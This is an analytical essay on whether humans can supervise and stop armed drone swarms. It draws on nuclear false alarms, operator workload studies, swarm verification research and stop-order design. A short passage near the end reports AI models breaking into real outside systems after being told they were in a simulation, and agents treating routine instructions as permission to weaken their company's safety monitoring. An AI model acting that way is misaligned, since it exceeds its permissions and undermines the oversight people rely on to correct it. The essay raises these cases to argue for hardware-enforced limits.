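Any case for borrowing from nuclear command has to account for its false alarms. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined an emergency call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that a radar on the west coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

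On 9 November, a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise fault.

During one of these alarms, Odom phoned his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

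NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers then changed the software to catch any repeat, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, reports that the change did not immediately identify the same error when it recurred three days later. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that NORAD's false events still had not stopped.

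The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that the Americans would open a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight glinting off clouds had caused the alarm, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. His superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

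Petrov had an advantage that a swarm's supervisor would lack. A surprise nuclear attack was so unlikely that crews were nearly always right to doubt a warning, and none of the 147 possible threats in the American record was an attack on North America. Nuclear crews learned from experience to distrust their screens, whereas someone supervising a swarm that was wrong once in 10,000 times would learn to trust the software. A wrong target would also look ordinary. Petrov was suspicious of a warning that showed five missiles, but one more lorry on a road would not raise the same suspicion. A person's doubt about the warning has the best record of any human check in nuclear history, and it would be one of the hardest to reproduce in a swarm.

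### Delegated authority and Perimeter

Nuclear decisions have not always stayed with the head of state either. In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him or left no time to consult him. More detailed instructions followed in 1959. Early in 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. According to Hays, Air Force generals authorised nuclear-armed bomber flights near Soviet borders without explicit presidential approval during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

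Eisenhower's arrangement resembles an order loaded into a swarm before launch. But as with Britain's sealed letters, a person still had to judge whether the situation was the one the leader had in mind.

The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Its equipment checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leaders. If it found them, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country.

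McGuire thinks Moscow automated because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order. A more reassuring argument for automation was that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when an alarm looks doubtful. But Perimeter, Moscow's automated Cold War system, still left the last step to people, according to Schwartz and Horowitz and the National Security Archive. Once launched, a fully autonomous armed swarm would have less human involvement than Perimeter did.

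### Whether the failures support more layers

Those who want to borrow nuclear safeguards can reply that the false alarms did not lead to war because the safeguards had several layers. Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 false alarms that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. Within minutes the command posts had three grounds for rejecting the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. American guidance calls for two independent sources of warning that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

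The political scientist Scott Sagan is less impressed. The National Security Archive summarises his view that the outcome also depended on timing, because the same alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have ended worse. He adds that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the fault lay in the system's design, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

Extra layers can also cause problems. On 3 June 1980 the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered standard precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond in kind. A defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet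 safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews, who had handled false data well, could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of false data. A layer in which people learn to dismiss warnings strengthens negative control but may weaken positive control.

The reply therefore succeeds only for some layers. Those that take almost no time transfer well. After June 1980, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like reports of an attack with the numbers set to zero. A swarm's designers can likewise ensure that no corrupted status message could pass for an order to strike. They can also require that an infrared sensor and a camera both identify a target. Layers that require people to confer take minutes, so they fit before a launch, or before a commander enlarges a swarm's area, but rarely between strikes.

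### What survives of the comparison

The always/never problem applies to swarms as well as to nuclear weapons. Pre-delegation is the closest nuclear parallel to an order loaded before launch, and both raise Bundy's worry that an order may be applied to a situation its author did not intend. Independent evidence is valuable in both cases, and in both a small fault can reach many command posts or weapons at once. The comparison is also fairly close for the decision to launch a very large swarm, which can be rare, deliberate and reserved for senior people.

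The nuclear comparison fails for individual strikes. Nuclear control relies on launch decisions being rare, on crews who expect alarms to be false, and on a small number of owners whose weapons outsiders can count. None of these conditions holds for swarms. However, swarm errors are frequent and mostly smaller, so an army can learn from them if it looks for them.

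## How many weapons one person can supervise

Kallenborn thinks an operator cannot follow thousands of drones at once. Petraeus and Flanagan would have commanders do most of their work before launch, so that nobody needs to follow them all. Whether human attention limits the size of a swarm is partly a factual question, but the published figures vary widely. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone missions, gives the 2019 baseline for military drones as at least one operator per aircraft. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. These figures describe different jobs, and the number of drones a person can handle depends mostly on the job.

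### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can manage before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it right. The formula is:

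fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies by itself, the operator has time to attend to eight others, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 15 + 1, or nine drones.

Nine is the maximum, possible only if the operator is busy every second and always turns to the right drone at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore lengthened the interaction time by the time a drone waits for attention. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds, the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1, or five. They also cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, an operator could supervise only six of the nine drones, even if none had to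 wait.

To measure how long drones wait for their operator, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version.

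Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. These lapses made up 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. They still made up 36 per cent in the version that fired automatically, which suggests that automation can remove much of the operator's work without ensuring that the operator notices trouble. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version.

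### Moving a group and judging its targets

The formula assumes that each robot needs its own share of attention. This doesn't hold for moving a swarm, because a person can command the whole group as one unit. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user draws the robots' gathering area on a touchscreen, and each robot computes its own movement. The drawing takes no longer for a hundred robots than for ten. The group counts as one robot in the formula, so an operator with a fan-out of nine could in principle move nine groups of fifty.

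An operator can send fifty drones to a village with one drawing, but the drawing doesn't show whether the man beside a particular lorry is a soldier. Each target needs its own judgment, so if a person must approve each strike, the work grows with the number of targets the drones find.

If 100 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, they propose ten targets a minute in total. If a person needs 20 seconds to examine each target, that is 200 seconds of work per minute, which takes at least four people. The table shows how the number of people changes with the time per target and with the 70 per cent limit on busy time. All the figures are illustrative.

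| Time to examine one target | People needed if always busy | People needed if busy at most 70 per cent of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 15 |

Real targets would also come in bursts. If the drones reached a vehicle park and each proposed a target in the same minute, four people would need more than eight minutes to work through them.

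On these assumptions, each target takes some of a supervisor's time, but this does not limit the size of the swarm. At 20 seconds per target and 70 per cent busy time, 10,000 drones would need about 480 people, which is a large staff but only about one person for every 21 drones. The arithmetic supports Kallenborn's objection about cost better than it supports the claim that control becomes impossible. The number of drones is also a poor guide to the supervisors' workload, since twenty drones over a busy road may propose more targets than a thousand over open sea.

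Having too few people delays strikes if they are in the loop, where they must approve each strike, but lets strikes happen unexamined if they are on the loop, where strikes go ahead unless someone vetoes them. If ten proposals arrive each minute, one person who needs 20 seconds per target can examine only three. The other seven wait in the first case and go ahead in the second.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

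The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which tested swarms in mock towns on army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and wheeled robots to survey buildings, find simulated enemies and secure a high-value target. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team had designed its system to let one operator run up to 250 vehicles. The commander chose from a menu of plays, and software usually picked the vehicles.

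The researchers measured workload by recording the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined estimates of mental, physical, visual, auditory and speech load into a score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) reached that level.

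The commander's workload was sometimes well above that average. On the day official visitors watched, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team had fallen back on just thirty simulated vehicles. Broken communications strained the commander for longer than a full swarm had, which is worrying for forces that expect to fight under jamming.

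The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day the team had 91 real vehicles, 74 of which set off in the first 35 minutes, and simulated ones brought the shift's total to 103. They were not all active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents, and a team member often told the commander which plays to run. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work among five roles. Its commander set objectives but did not directly command the swarm.

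For weapons, the study's biggest omission is target recognition. Printed square codes stood in for enemies, bystanders and bombs, and a robot that read a code looked up what it represented, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the commander's workload. Their study provides good evidence that one trained person can send about a hundred robots around a town, but almost none that the same person could approve the robots' strikes.

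The workload scores have weaknesses too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual score came from a model of someone supervising a single drone, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job. Stress seems to have inflated the physical score, which may have made overload look more common than it was. But there were only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, and ordinary soldiers would probably find the job harder.

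The commanders' later comments are more revealing than the 3 per cent. One felt "red lined" when unable to leave the choice of vehicles to the software. Real and simulated drones were mixed, and launching a real one by mistake could have hurt the safety crew. This was the closest the exercise came to approving strikes one at a time, because each choice needed separate thought and an error could injure someone. The same commander recalled "flying blind" during periods when the display ran half a minute or more behind events.

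In the last shift, both commanders ran the swarm and split the town between them. The one wearing sensors never reached overload and reported a lighter workload than usual. The other reported a heavier one, partly because of the need to work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. Since sharing control can add work, four people approving targets may get through less than four times as much as one person.

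### Boredom, misplaced trust and sudden changes

None of the 12,181 scores was low enough to count as underload, so the exercise can't show how boredom affects supervisors. A swarm searching empty country might leave its supervisor with almost nothing to do for hours. Cummings and other researchers at MIT studied this in a four-hour simulation where people supervised several unmanned vehicles and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted almost half the time. MIT News reports that the best performer concentrated for most of the session, but the next best did almost as well while distracted nearly a third of the time. Some distraction may even help people stay alert. These results are less reassuring when an operator has 30 seconds to veto a strike than when an alert can wait a minute or two.

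Supervisors can also misjudge how long a robot can safely go without attention. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can actually manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. They found that two common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and that the error grows as the person's estimate becomes less accurate.

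In the earlier example, each drone can operate alone for 120 seconds. An operator who trusts the drones for only 60 seconds returns too soon and can serve only five. An operator who trusts them for 240 seconds leaves each drone in trouble almost half the time, so only about five of nine are working properly at any moment. Both errors leave about five working drones, but too much trust is far more dangerous if the drones are armed, because a neglected drone may attack the wrong target. Perkins and colleagues studied teams of robots in general, so their evidence on weapons is indirect.

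Swarms also shrink and grow during a battle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm gained or lost two drones between clips, but it dropped when the swarm grew by eight. After the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than its new size alone would explain. An army that merges two swarms mid-battle might therefore want to do it gradually.

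Hunt and colleagues recognise that the task was artificial, since software could flag a missing drone by itself. They also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) likewise describes managing a whole swarm with one operator as a problem researchers are still working on.

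### What "controlled" meant in the Chinese test

The Chinese figure of 200 drones comes from a test by the National University of Defence Technology, which the state broadcaster CCTV showed on 20 January 2026. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that several vehicles launched fixed-wing drones, which divided the work among themselves by "autonomous negotiation". Some scouted, some jammed or acted as decoys, and others attacked. They could plan their own routes under interference. The footage showed researchers watching the drones' status on a screen. *PLA Watch 14* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) also describes algorithms that assign the tasks and switch drones between roles.

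"Controlled" therefore seems to mean that one soldier could launch the swarm and give it a mission. Neither account mentions the soldier approving targets, and neither gives an error rate or any measure of workload.

A second Chinese system, Atlas, appeared on television in March. One command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 drones, and CCTV compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. In CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer says the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and will now strike it autonomously. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes engineers who say the drones can finish a mission with no signal and "without human controls".

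If 96 drones operate without human controls, one person can control them only in the sense of giving the mission order. The claims are plausible in that sense, but they don't show how many drones one person can pay attention to, because if nobody examines the targets, one person could launch 2,000 drones almost as easily as 200.

### Whether filtering relieves the operator

An army short of reviewers could let software decide which alerts reach them. The OFFSET interface did some of this by showing only the most relevant objects unless the commander asked to see them all. *GURU* proposes that people concentrate on the mission's purpose, limits, exceptions and authorisation. This can save a lot of time, but the software may then decide what counts as an exception.

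Software that may approve strikes takes over more human judgment than software that may only reject them. A swarm might propose ten targets a minute to a person who can examine three. If the software discards the seven weakest proposals, the person still judges every strike, and the software's mistakes mostly result in missed targets. If it approves the seven strongest and sends the three doubtful ones to the person, the person is just as busy, but seven strikes a minute go ahead on the software's judgment alone. The second arrangement will tempt commanders because it gives up fewer targets.

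Filtering software that only rejects targets still makes the reviewer's job harder, because the remaining errors are rarer. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and the software removes 8 of those and nothing else. The reviewer then sees one wrong target in every 46 instead of one in every 10, and can more easily slip into approving everything. The reviewer may also miss the two remaining errors unless they have evidence the software lacked, such as a view from another drone.

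Highlighting can distract people from whatever it leaves out. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its three users fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the harder sessions, their drones tended to wait longer for attention than those of people who had the same timeline without the advice. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that alerts may not always help.

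Software can also reduce the operator's workload by grouping targets, for instance by presenting a column of twelve vehicles as a single decision. This is reasonable if the twelve belong together. But if the software has included an ambulance that was driving behind the column, the operator's one approval covers the ambulance too. To catch the mistake, the operator would have to look at each vehicle, which would use up much of the time the grouping saved.

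## Whether a swarm can be predicted, tested and stopped

Even with enough time and help, an operator has to know what an order will make the swarm do and have a way to cancel the order. A commander who sets limits before launch has to predict the swarm's behaviour even earlier. Critics doubt that anyone can do this, because much of that behaviour is not written into any single drone's program.

### How simple rules produce a group pattern

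Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated robots with a typical set of flocking rules in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each robot moves away from a neighbour closer than 1.5 metres and towards one further than 3 metres away. Otherwise it keeps its current direction, which it resets every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Robots that can sense one another end up travelling together in the same direction, although each rule covers only a robot and its neighbours.

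Small changes to the rules produce very different group behaviour. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues gave each robot three responses to its neighbours: repel, align and cohere. The robots flock when aligning has the most weight, gather at one point when cohering has the most, and scatter when only repelling has any weight.

The same rules can produce patterns nobody wants. Suppose a flock meets a tower block and half the drones pass on each side. If the halves come out too far apart to sense each other, no rule brings them back together, and the operator has two swarms even though no drone has malfunctioned.

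*The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) argues that a swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their advantages. This is a fair warning about flocking rules, but engineers can also add rules that natural swarms don't follow, such as a fixed boundary.

### Why testing each drone is not enough

Verbruggen points out that engineers can confirm that every drone meets its specification and still not know how the group will behave. For example, a drone that always turns back at the edge of a forbidden zone when flying alone may cross it in a swarm, because its response to five neighbours crowding up behind it outweighs its response to the edge. Testing drones individually would not reveal this, however many tests were run.

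No one can test every situation a swarm could be in. If each of 100 drones is either searching, attacking or returning, the swarm has 3^100 possible combinations, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would take roughly 10^31 years, even without accounting for the drones' positions, speeds and batteries.

The number is far smaller if the drones are interchangeable. Then it matters only how many are searching, attacking and returning, and 100 drones can be divided among those three states in 5,151 ways. But this simplification discards each drone's identity and position. It could show that no more than ten drones ever attack at once, but it couldn't rule out that one of them is above a clinic.

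### What a proof can establish

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system can never reach a forbidden state, or to find a sequence of events that leads to one. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case in the model.

Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, tried to prove that a swarm of robots would synchronise. Each robot flashes a light and adjusts its timing to the others until all flash together. Their first model had 3 possible transitions for one robot and 58,728 for eight. After rewriting the model and improving the method, they could prove in under four minutes that 280 robots would synchronise.

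That proof assumed that each robot's clock started at an exactly known value. When the starting values could lie anywhere within a range one hundredth of a cycle wide, the method worked for two robots but exceeded its one-minute time limit with three. A longer run might handle a few more. The uncertain case is the realistic one, because a drone can never measure its position exactly.

Other researchers have also found that the number of robots is the main obstacle. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) allowed up to five days for each check of a flocking algorithm, and adding robots lengthened the checks more than enlarging the area did. A proof for a small group sometimes also holds for any larger one. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a way to find the group size at which this happens,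 but such a size does not always exist.

Whether a swarm can be proved safe also depends on timing. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied simple robots moving around a ring of unspecified size. A computer can always decide whether the robots' algorithm is safe if they move in step, but no general procedure can decide this for every algorithm if each robot moves in its own time. It can still be decided for some algorithms, so the result doesn't rule out a proof about a particular swarm.

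Better tools will probably let proofs cover more robots, but they will not by themselves solve the problem of stating what to prove. "All robots flash together" is easy to write as mathematics, while "the swarm never attacks a bus" requires an exact description of how a bus looks to a camera in every light and from every angle.

### Simulated robots and real ones

Simulation avoids some of these difficulties, but its results depend on how well the simulator matches the world. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared ways of testing five robots that fetched platforms in a mock cloakroom and were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. A simple simulation, a detailed one, formal models built from both simulations' data, and trials with real robots all showed robots entering the zone.

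The detailed simulation showed less serious violations than the real trials. In runs lasting 200 seconds, a robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in the simulation and 73 in reality. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer area for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 in reality. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the robots wandered at random and the researchers ran only ten detailed simulations and five real trials.

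The cloakroom is better evidence about simulators than about emergent behaviour. The robots had no instruction to avoid the exit, so a robot working alone could have broken the rule. The formal models used data from the simulations, so their agreement with the simulations is not independent confirmation.

Outdoor evidence is even scarcer. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarm methods and found that only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 per cent involved more than three drones.

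### Checking the swarm in flight

Phillips and colleagues then flew eight drones outdoors with a safety check that does not depend on predicting the whole group. Every half second, each drone computed a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcast it. If its box overlapped one it received, the drone braked and hovered.

To test this, the ground station sent all eight drones to the same point at the same height, imitating a faulty command. The drones detected every forced collision, on average 3.2 seconds before it would have happened, although only about 60 per cent of their messages arrived. Repetition made up for the losses, because if each message has a 40 per cent chance of going missing, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99 per cent.

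This is the most encouraging result for limiting a swarm's behaviour, because a similar check could keep drones inside an area or stop them after a set time. The check works for limits that a drone can compute from position and time, but it cannot determine whether a target is lawful. Braking is also safe only for aircraft that can hover. The 99 per cent figure holds only if messages are lost independently of each other, and a jammer may block all five.

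In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose running such checks on a separate hardware monitor that can overrule the swarm software. Their design is for civilian search and rescue and has not been built. They calculate that the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91 per cent of the faults that threaten safe flight.

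### When an operator should wait

In the fan-out formula, a robot does worse the longer its operator neglects it. But a swarm may do better for a while if its operator leaves it alone, because it needs time to settle after each order. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

Walker and colleagues ran an experiment in which 21 people each steered 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm found little. The operator could order a direction, stop the robots, or switch on rules that kept them together at a safe spacing. The simulation imitated navigation errors by making each robot misread the ordered direction slightly differently. The robots then averaged out their errors, but each new direction introduced new ones and the averaging had to start again.

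Everyone did the task three times: without delay, with a delay of ten seconds each way, and with the same delay plus a display predicting where the robots would be. The table gives the averages.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means a more closely linked swarm) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

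When people had to wait for feedback, they gave fewer orders and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. It supports the idea that waiting helps keep a swarm together, but less clearly that waiting helps it succeed, since the same people found the most targets and gave the most orders when there was no delay. The predictive display recovered most of the loss from the delay.

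People can learn to time their orders better. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that participants gave new orders close to the best moment, and that displays showing how close the robots were to agreement could help. But Li and colleagues report that people almost always act before the best moment. Acting early can do harm. Verbruggen gives the example of a partly broken-up swarm that fragments further when its operator keeps ordering it to regroup.

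An operator who sees a swarm drifting towards a hospital won't wait for it to settle before ordering it to stop, and shouldn't have to. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the stop order switched off the motors, so each robot could obey without reaching agreement with its neighbours. A stop order for a weapon swarm should also let each weapon obey independently, although a drone in the air needs a safer response than switching off its motors.

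### Stopping a swarm, step by step

Verbruggen reports that some researchers doubt whether an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that had begun to act dangerously. The operator must send an order, and the drones must receive it, authenticate it, pass it to one another and obey it, and any of these steps can fail.

**Sending.** The operator first has to see that something is wrong. With the ten-second delays in the experiment, the picture is ten seconds old and the order takes another ten to arrive. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in those 20 seconds, even if the operator reacts instantly.

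**Receiving.** Jamming can block a stop order completely, and ordinary message loss can keep it from reaching some drones. Suppose an operator broadcasts the order to 100 drones, and each broadcast has a 60 per cent chance of reaching each drone, as in the outdoor flights. If the losses are independent, any particular drone has almost certainly received the order after five broadcasts, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 has not. Ten broadcasts cut this chance to about 1 per cent.

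If the drones check signatures, as in the nuclear-style schemes, they will reject a stop order that interference has garbled. Designers could require weaker proof of authenticity for a stop order than for an attack order. That would make mistakes easier to halt, but it would also make it easier for an enemy to stop the swarm with a forged order.

Drones that hear a recall order can pass it on to those that don't. Li and colleagues cite research in which the way a command travelled through a swarm changed the speed at which the robots agreed by up to a thousandfold. Flocking rules can work against a recall. Suppose one drone hears the order and turns west for home while its five neighbours fly east. If it keeps averaging its direction with theirs, the result still points east, and it turns round again. A recall therefore has to switch off the flocking rule in every drone that receives it.

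A drone with a broken receiver can't obey an order to stop, even if its warhead still works, and no drone can call back a bomb it has dropped. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes an experiment in which a partly failed robot caused a swarm more trouble than a completely failed one. A damaged drone, unlike a crashed one, may keep sending its neighbours wrong positions.

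Even then, the operator may not know whether the order worked, because seven drones that have gone silent may have crashed or may still be searching for targets.

### What drones do when the link fails

A stop order may never reach a drone, so designers have to decide in advance what the drone does when it loses contact. The four usual choices all have drawbacks for an armed swarm.

| Default | Main advantage | Main danger |
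| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to base | Ends the attack and saves the drones | Needs reliable navigation, and the enemy may follow armed drones home |
| Land | Can work when navigation is poor | Leaves live weapons where civilians or the enemy may find them |
| Self-disable | Ends the attack fastest and makes captured drones less useful | Drones may fall on people, and a jammer can destroy the whole swarm |
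| Continue | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Giacomossi and colleagues combine the first two. Their drones return to base when they lose contact and land when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. This makes sense for search and rescue, but in war an enemy who jammed both radio and navigation could make every drone land where the enemy chose.

The definition of a lost link also matters. In their design, a drone turns back when it stops receiving a regular signal from the rest of the swarm. If jamming cut off the operator but not the links between drones, that signal might continue and no drone would turn back. An armed drone would need a separate timer that only a message from its commander could reset.

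No default is best for every mission. For drones attacking radars in an empty area, continuing for a few minutes and then returning may be reasonable. Over a town, ending the attack at once is much safer for civilians, and an army unwilling to do that probably shouldn't send the swarm there. The commander should set the default, along with the other limits in the mission order.

### One fault in every drone

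A swarm can lose several drones and carry on, but this protects it only against faults that affect drones separately. Phillips and colleagues installed the same software package on all eight of their drones. This let them test it once in simulation and update the fleet quickly, but it also gave every drone the same flaw.

Each drone had 5 milliseconds to compute its box. In the first outdoor flights, the slowest calculation on each of the eight drones took 15 or 16 milliseconds, because the program started another round whenever any time was left. The overrun did no harm because each cycle lasted half a second, and the team corrected it. If the overrun had filled the whole cycle, all eight drones could have stopped checking for collisions at the same time.

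Shared faults also undermine reliability calculations. Giacomossi and colleagues assume two independent navigation channels, each failing about once in 10,000 hours, so that both fail together about once in 100 million hours. If both channels run the same software and one bug disables the pair once in a million hours, total failure becomes about a hundred times as frequent, and a third channel with the same bug would hardly help.

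Faults can also come from outside the swarm. In simulations, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) found more weaknesses to false satellite signals as swarms grew. Keeping the stop mechanism separate, so that a bug in the swarm software does not also disable it, is only a partial remedy but costs less than writing different software for different drones.

### If a general AI model coordinates the swarm

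A general AI model could take a commander's order in ordinary language and might cope with situations that no rule covers. But testers could not list all the plans it might produce, and recent models have exceeded their instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described tests in which the company's models broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

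These cases involved software agents, not weapons, and they do not show how often a swarm coordinator would do the same. But they suggest that the boundary, the time limit and the stop order should be built into hardware that the model cannot change, because a written instruction to respect them would not be enough.

### Centralised swarms with fixed behaviours

Armies can avoid much of this by building more conservative swarms. If one computer plans for the whole group and chooses from a short list of tested manoeuvres, the commander can see the plan before approving it, and engineers have far fewer situations to check. Drones that move in step are also easier to analyse mathematically. Emergent behaviour therefore justifies caution about some designs but does not show that every swarm is unpredictable.

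However, such a swarm has the usual weaknesses of central control, since it needs high bandwidth and depends on its leader. Fixed manoeuvres also limit the commander. Verbruggen notes that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions rather than the operator's, so the operator may have no suitable order for a situation the designers did not foresee. An enemy who has seen the same manoeuvres repeatedly can also prepare for them.

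## What happens when engagements outpace human decisions

An operator can veto an attack only if the stop order arrives before the strike. In that time, the image has to reach the operator's screen, and the operator has to notice it, understand it and send a command back. Some critics think drones fight too fast for this. Whether they are right depends mostly on how early someone sees the attack coming and whether the drone has to fire immediately.

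### Ten seconds to decide

Suppose soldiers at a small post detect an armed drone 400 metres away, closing at 40 metres a second. It will hit in ten seconds. If the sensor and display take one second and the operator takes three to notice, six seconds remain to judge what the object is and whether to shoot it down. If eight drones attack together, the operator has three-quarters of a second for each, and nobody can weigh evidence in that time. The operator would actually have even less time, because the defenders' shots also need time to arrive.

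These numbers are illustrative, and they change greatly if the defenders see farther or the attackers can wait. The table keeps the speed, the eight drones and the four lost seconds the same.

| Situation | Total time | Time left to judge | Time per drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders detect the drones at 400 metres | 10 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Defenders detect them at 2 kilometres | 50 seconds | 46 seconds | about 6 seconds |
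| Defenders detect them at 6.6 kilometres | 165 seconds | 161 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Attacking drones circle for five minutes before striking | 300 seconds | 296 seconds | 37 seconds |

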